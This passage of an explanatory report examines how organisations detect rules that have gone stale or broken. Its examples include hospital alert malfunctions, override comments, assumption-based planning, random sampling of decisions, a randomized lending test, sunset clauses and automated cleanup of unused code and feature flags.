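*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes 68 faulty alert rules from 14 American sites. Of these, 37 were wrong from the first day. The other 31 failed later, often because somebody changed a drug code, a laboratory code or the surrounding software. Users reported 37 of the 68 faults. Analysts found 17 in the firing data and five in the reasons staff gave for overriding alerts, and the rest turned up in other ways, such as testing. These counts partly reflect where the researchers looked, since they searched some of the logs themselves.

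#### Complaints

Users mostly complained about alerts that should not have appeared, and seldom about missing ones. One hospital sent its scan orders to an outside service that judged whether each scan was appropriate. When a faulty connection stopped the replies for four days, alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to none. Nobody complained, but automated monitoring of the number of alerts detected the fault.

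Complaints can also fail to reach anyone who could act on them. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four faults at a Boston hospital and found that users often knew about problems that safety managers and software developers were mostly unaware of. Britain's pensions department similarly kept no count of people who complained of underpayment.

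A refused loan applicant sees only the refusal, whereas a doctor can see that the patient is already taking the recommended drug. Complaints would probably reveal the problem with the two-digit month field, because an applicant with eight years in a job knows they are not new to it. They would be unlikely to reveal that the 620 cutoff is too high.

#### Firing counts

The Boston hospital had a rule that reminded doctors to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Existing patients kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients would not have needed one for a year, so the firing count did not change at first. It then drifted down as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. One of the researchers discovered the fault by accident in February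 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration. The researchers estimated that the rule had fired about 29% less often than it should have.

They then plotted how often each of the 201 active alerts had fired over time. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Somebody had added two empty conditions to the rule, apparently by mistake, and the hospital missed an estimated 176,708 reminders in 850 days. One child could account for several of these. The graphs were easy to make, and the gap had been in the data for years.

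Software can do some of this checking. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, a study of cancer registries, describes an earlier comparison in which all six statistical methods found the known faults in clinical alert systems. Finding known faults is easier than avoiding false alarms, so a hospital would also want to know how many sound rules each method flagged. Alerts also rise and fall for ordinary reasons, such as the end of the flu season.

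A steady firing count does not prove that a rule is sound. If the rule was wrong from its first day, there is no earlier, correct count to compare with. The count also would not change if only a lender's default rates fell.

#### Overrides

Staff override most alerts, so a high override rate means little by itself. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) reports that staff do not accept about 90% of alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted Mayo Clinic staff in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the eleven had stable override rates averaging 95%, and the hospital's experts attributed four of those eight to regulatory requirements. Sorting the alerts by number of overrides would have put several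 that the hospital had to keep near the top.

Overrides of the other three alerts rose sharply, and the team investigated one, which warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, around the time the hospital ended universal masking for COVID-19. The team found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Hospital practice had changed, and design and staff habits added to the problem. The sudden rise in overrides was a useful clue here, but one case is little evidence of how often such a rise is a false alarm.

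The most direct test of overrides as a warning signal is *Cranky comments* (2019), by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues. They took the 120 alert rules that had drawn at least ten typed comments at a Boston hospital group, read a sample of the comments for each rule and checked them against patients' records. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, then tried three ways of ranking the rules to see which put the 75 faulty ones at the top.

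| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| How often staff commented | 8 | 0.49 |
| Share of comments with annoyed words or punctuation | 16 | 0.72 |
| Share that a trained text classifier flagged | 17 | 0.74 |
| Random order, on average | 12.3 | 0.50 |

The wording of doctors' comments helped reveal faulty rules, though the number of comments did not. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a heart drug, for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database had filed carvedilol under a different class. Doctors replied with comments such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid", but nobody had been reading them. The hospital group now emails the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the rules, with the annoyed ones highlighted.

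Aaron and colleagues classed a rule as broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic. However, they did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so the 75 broken rules they found, or 27% of all the rules in use, may be too low a count. The method also depends on staff writing comments. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 38% of overrides and typed their own words for fewer than 0.5%. About two-thirds of those typed entries were nonsense, such as one letter repeated.

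Fully automated rules produce no overrides. A loan officer who could reverse a refusal at a score of 619 would leave a record of each reversal, and the lender could later see how those loans turned out. The lender lost that evidence when, to save money, it took people out of the decision.

### Signals in the paperwork

The evidence for the remaining signals comes from individual cases, because nobody seems to have tested them the way Aaron tested comments.

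The Mayo alert supports treating the lack of an owner as a warning signal. Mayo's panel of more than thirty experts, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and analysts, was unfamiliar with the infection alert. Somebody had designed it for infection-control administrators and it was later changed to interrupt nurses and doctors. A list of rules with no recorded owner would have drawn attention to it earlier. An old organisation may have too many such rules for the list to be useful, so it would do better to start with those that affect the most people.

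Comparing changes in the law with changes in code would have caught the Australian cancellations, but it relies on accurate records. When the Boston researchers looked up the lead-test rule in the hospital's change log, they found no entry since 2006. An automatic log showed several edits, but a fault had scrambled their order, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained. A lawyer who compared new statutes with a log like that could misjudge which rules were up to date.

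Most amendments need no new code, so the comparison would produce many false alarms. An agency could clear them by having somebody record why no change is needed. However, the Australian agencies recorded that they had identified no impacts, and they were wrong, so whoever records the reason would need to have read the code as well as the amendment.

Unanswered questions about a rule are easy to count, and the best measure is probably how long an answer takes. Britain's pensions department took about seven months to confirm underpayments that outsiders had reported. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" a year before the amendment took effect. A prompt reply isn't reassuring if it only repeats what the asker doubted.

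### Watching the assumption itself

All these signals are symptoms, and a rule may go stale without showing any of them. Another approach is to write down what must be true for a rule to be right and then watch whether it is still true. The research institute RAND developed a method for this, mainly for the US Army. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), explains it in five steps:

1. List the assumptions in a plan.
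2. Pick out those that are "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success rests on them, and also vulnerable to future events.
3. For each of these, choose a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption is broken or dangerously weak.
4. Take shaping actions, which help the assumption stay true.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar gives the example of a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost. For the lender, a load-bearing assumption is that people scoring 620 default about 10% of the time. A signpost could be a default rate below 7% among borrowers scoring 620 to 639. A shaping action would be a contract that makes the score company give notice before it changes its formula. A hedging action would be to keep enough data on low scorers to set a new cut-off quickly.

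The method suits old rules because, as Dewar points out, a successful plan's assumptions can get buried in standard procedures and become hard to challenge once everybody accepts them. But it is designed for people who have a plan in front of them. The lender could have applied it in an afternoon when the analyst chose 620, whereas anyone applying it today would first have to work out what the analyst assumed.

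Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, adapted the idea to engineering. A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Industries have spent decades looking for general ones, such as maintenance backlogs, with little progress. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle before it lost *Columbia* in 2003, and none helped predict the loss. Leveson instead derives indicators from the assumptions that a particular system's safety depends on. Each indicator includes the assumption it tests, how and when to check that assumption, and what to do if it has failed. People should decide on that action in advance, because they tend to explain away bad news.

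The method also doesn't require estimating how likely an assumption is to fail. Any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime goes on the list. This would have helped at Ariane, where engineers left one value unprotected because they judged that it could not get too large. The drawback is that the list gets long, since nearly anything a lender assumes about its customers could plausibly change. Leveson reports that an analysis of NASA's new safety organisation identified 250 risks, most of which did not need continual checking.

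Developers of self-driving cars use a more formal kind of warning signal. They write a safety case, which is an argument that the car is safe, and tie measurements called safety performance indicators to particular claims in it. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and someone has to re-examine that part of the argument. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the writing of UL 4600, a standard that requires these indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that they are needed because frequent software updates, changes in the environment and unforeseen situations can all invalidate a safety case after the car is on the road.

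The lender can tell from a population stability index of 0.3 that something about its applicants has changed. If an indicator is tied to a claim, the lender can also tell which belief is now wrong.

#### Whether it works

The evidence on these warning signals is thin. In a trial at a drinking-water plant, Dokas and colleagues used an extension of Leveson's method and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to adopt. The method did well at finding signs that experienced people had missed, but the trial did not establish whether any of the 14 later warned of real trouble. Leveson also found it feasible to document the assumptions behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but calls this experience anecdotal.

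Dewar concedes that prevented surprises are hard to count, and offers examples instead. In late 2000 the method's users pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The planning chief agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. The example shows that the method can find a forgotten assumption, but possibly too late for anyone to act on it.

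Hospital data would allow a better test. Researchers could write down the assumptions behind 100 alert rules, watch them for two years, and count how many faults the indicators revealed before users, firing counts or comments did.

### How many cases to check

An organisation without good signals can simply check some decisions at random. If a share p of all decisions contain a certain error, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

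1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of decisions with the error | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of finding an error, an organisation needs to check about 3 / p cases.

The formula holds only if the checker always recognises the error. If the checker recognises it only a share q of the time, p becomes p × q. The Australian quality checkers believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so q was zero for that error, and they could have checked every case without finding it. The lender has the same problem, because a checker who sees a score of 612 and a minimum of 620 will mark the refusal as correct.

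The source of the sample also matters. Suppose a rule decides one case in 500 and is wrong half the time. Its wrong decisions are then 0.1% of the total, and 300 random checks across all decisions would find at least one of them only 26% of the time. Ten random checks of that rule's own decisions would find at least one 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). Sampling by rule takes far fewer checks, but the system has to record which rule made each decision.

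The same formula shows why comparing many subgroups causes false alarms. Suppose an analyst compares 20 groups with the overall result, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An analyst who finds a single gap should therefore check new data before calling the rule stale.

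### Lending to people the rule refuses

The lender can learn directly whether the 620 cut-off is too high only by lending to some people who score below it. In the earlier example, 200 people a year apply with scores of 600 to 619. Their default rate was 12% when the analyst set the cut-off and may now be 5%. The lender could pick 100 of them at random, lend to them on ordinary terms and count the defaults after two years.

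The lender should expect about 12 defaults if nothing has changed and five if the rate has fallen. The counts will vary by chance, so it needs to choose a cutoff in advance.

| Conclude that the rate has fallen if there are | Chance of being right if it is now 5% | Chance of being wrong if it is still 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 defaults or fewer | 87% | 8% |
| 8 defaults or fewer | 94% | 14% |

One hundred loans therefore separate the two possibilities fairly well. With 300 loans and a line at 23 defaults, the chance of each kind of mistake would fall to about 2% or less, but finding 300 applicants would take at least a year and a half. A smaller change would be much harder to detect. If the true rate were 9%, the lender would want to lower its cut-off, since it breaks even at 10%, but a test of 100 loans would often lead it to the wrong decision.

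The applicants must be chosen at random. If loan officers pick the 100 who seem most reliable, their default rate will be lower than the whole group's.

#### What the test costs

If the default rate is still 12%, the lender loses $200 a loan, or $20,000 in all. If it has fallen to 5%, the lender earns $50,000 from the test itself. With a 10% chance that the rule is stale, as assumed earlier, the test's expected cost is 0.9 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $50,000 = $13,000, plus administration.

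The lender would have its answer about three years after the start, because it needs a year to find the applicants and two more to see how they repay. If the rule has only five years left, the lender could use the answer for two of them. Correcting a stale rule would gain the lender $100,000 a year, and lowering a sound one would lose it $40,000 a year. Counting both over those two years, the expected benefit at the seven-default line is about $12,000, slightly less than the cost of the loans. With ten years left, it is about $42,000. The test is therefore a better investment for rules likely to stay in use for a long time, which includes most of those in this report.

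Between five and 12 of the 100 borrowers would probably default, and some could end up with a damaged credit record or face court action. The lender would have knowingly made loans that, by its own figures, might be too risky. Choosing by lot also means that two people with the same score can get different answers. US mortgage lenders must also make a reasonable judgement that each borrower can repay, so they could not simply ignore applicants' finances.

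On the other hand, if the default rate is 5%, the current rule already harms most of the 200 every year. The test seems defensible if the lender keeps the loans small, tells borrowers that it is testing its criteria, and absorbs the losses without pursuing people who default. But gentler treatment may change how people repay, which would make the result less reliable.

A benefit office can often check more cheaply whether its refusals were wrong, because it can investigate a random sample of refused claims without paying anyone by mistake. Random checks for fraud are harder to justify. For these, the Dutch student-grant agency would have needed to inspect the homes of students with low risk scores, nearly all of whom had presumably done nothing wrong.

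### Expiry dates

An organisation can also make somebody look at a rule by giving it an expiry date. Legislators call this a sunset clause. The rule stops on a fixed day unless somebody renews it, so a neglected rule lapses instead of staying in force.

Renewal can become routine. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. The powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament renewed or replaced them for more than 25 years, until a permanent law took effect. The renewals may have been justified, since the violence also continued, but the expiry date did not make the powers temporary. In the United States, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times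 before letting them lapse in 2020.

Expiry dates have had more effect in Texas, where they apply to whole agencies. A commission with its own staff studies each agency, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. Dozens have closed since 1977. The staff probably matter more than the deadline, because their job is to find out whether the agency is still needed.

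A lender would struggle to do the same for every rule. If it had 300 rules that each expired after five years, it would have to review about 60 a year, which would cost $3.6 million at $60,000 a review. Managers would soon find a cheaper substitute, most likely a form that somebody signs. The 2011 banking guidance came close to allowing this by letting the yearly review of a model just confirm earlier work. At Mayo, the people who propose a new alert must report on it within three months, but that report can't catch an alert that goes stale years later.

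One defence against stale rules is to require evidence with each renewal. Whoever renews the 620 cutoff would have to enter the current default rate for people scoring 620 to 639 next to the 10% that the analyst relied on for a score of 620. That takes an hour and at least checks an assumption. Rules that affect few people or rest on a stable law could go much longer before expiring.

An expiry date can also stop a good rule because nobody renewed it. Wright and colleagues describe a hospital where somebody had to switch on the flu-vaccination reminder each autumn. In two separate years the person responsible was on leave, and the reminder never appeared. A rule that protects people should therefore stay on after its expiry date and send increasingly urgent requests for review. The lender could take a middle course when its cut-off expires by sending applicants who score 600 to 619, about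 four a week, to a loan officer. The officer's decisions would begin to produce the missing data.

### Deleting code that no longer does anything

Large software firms have automated part of this work. Google runs thousands of experiments on its products at any time, each controlled by a flag, a setting that determines which version of the code runs. Programmers are supposed to remove the flag when an experiment ends, but they often do not. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) explains that Google's experiment system can list stale flags, defined as those whose value has not changed for a long time. Google then uses AI to find each mention of a stale flag, delete it, remove any code that can no longer run and update the tests.

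At Meta, a tool that finds and removes unused code and data has deleted millions of lines of code and petabytes of data, according to *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025). The delivery company DoorDash uses a group of language-model agents to clean up feature flags, according to *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

This approach would probably have removed Knight Capital's Power Peg, which sat unused on its servers for nine years. It is much less useful against stale rules in benefit systems and credit scoring, because those rules are still used to make decisions. Google's definition depends on a flag that has only one value, but the 620 credit score cutoff produces both acceptances and refusals every day, so a tool that looks for unused code would not detect it.

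Clean-up after a successful experiment can even remove a clue to a rule's origin. The winning version becomes the ordinary code and the flag disappears, so a later reader would have to search the version history to learn that the rule's number came from an experiment, and when.

Firms also have good reasons to spend their effort elsewhere. Engineers and managers at Meta came up with more than 20 criteria for choosing which code to improve. They mainly aimed to improve code that is risky, takes a lot of effort and changes often, and to leave alone code that rarely changes and plays no part in outages. That is a sensible way to save programmers' time, but it would put the lender's 620, which nobody has edited since 1998 and which has never caused an outage, near the bottom of the list.
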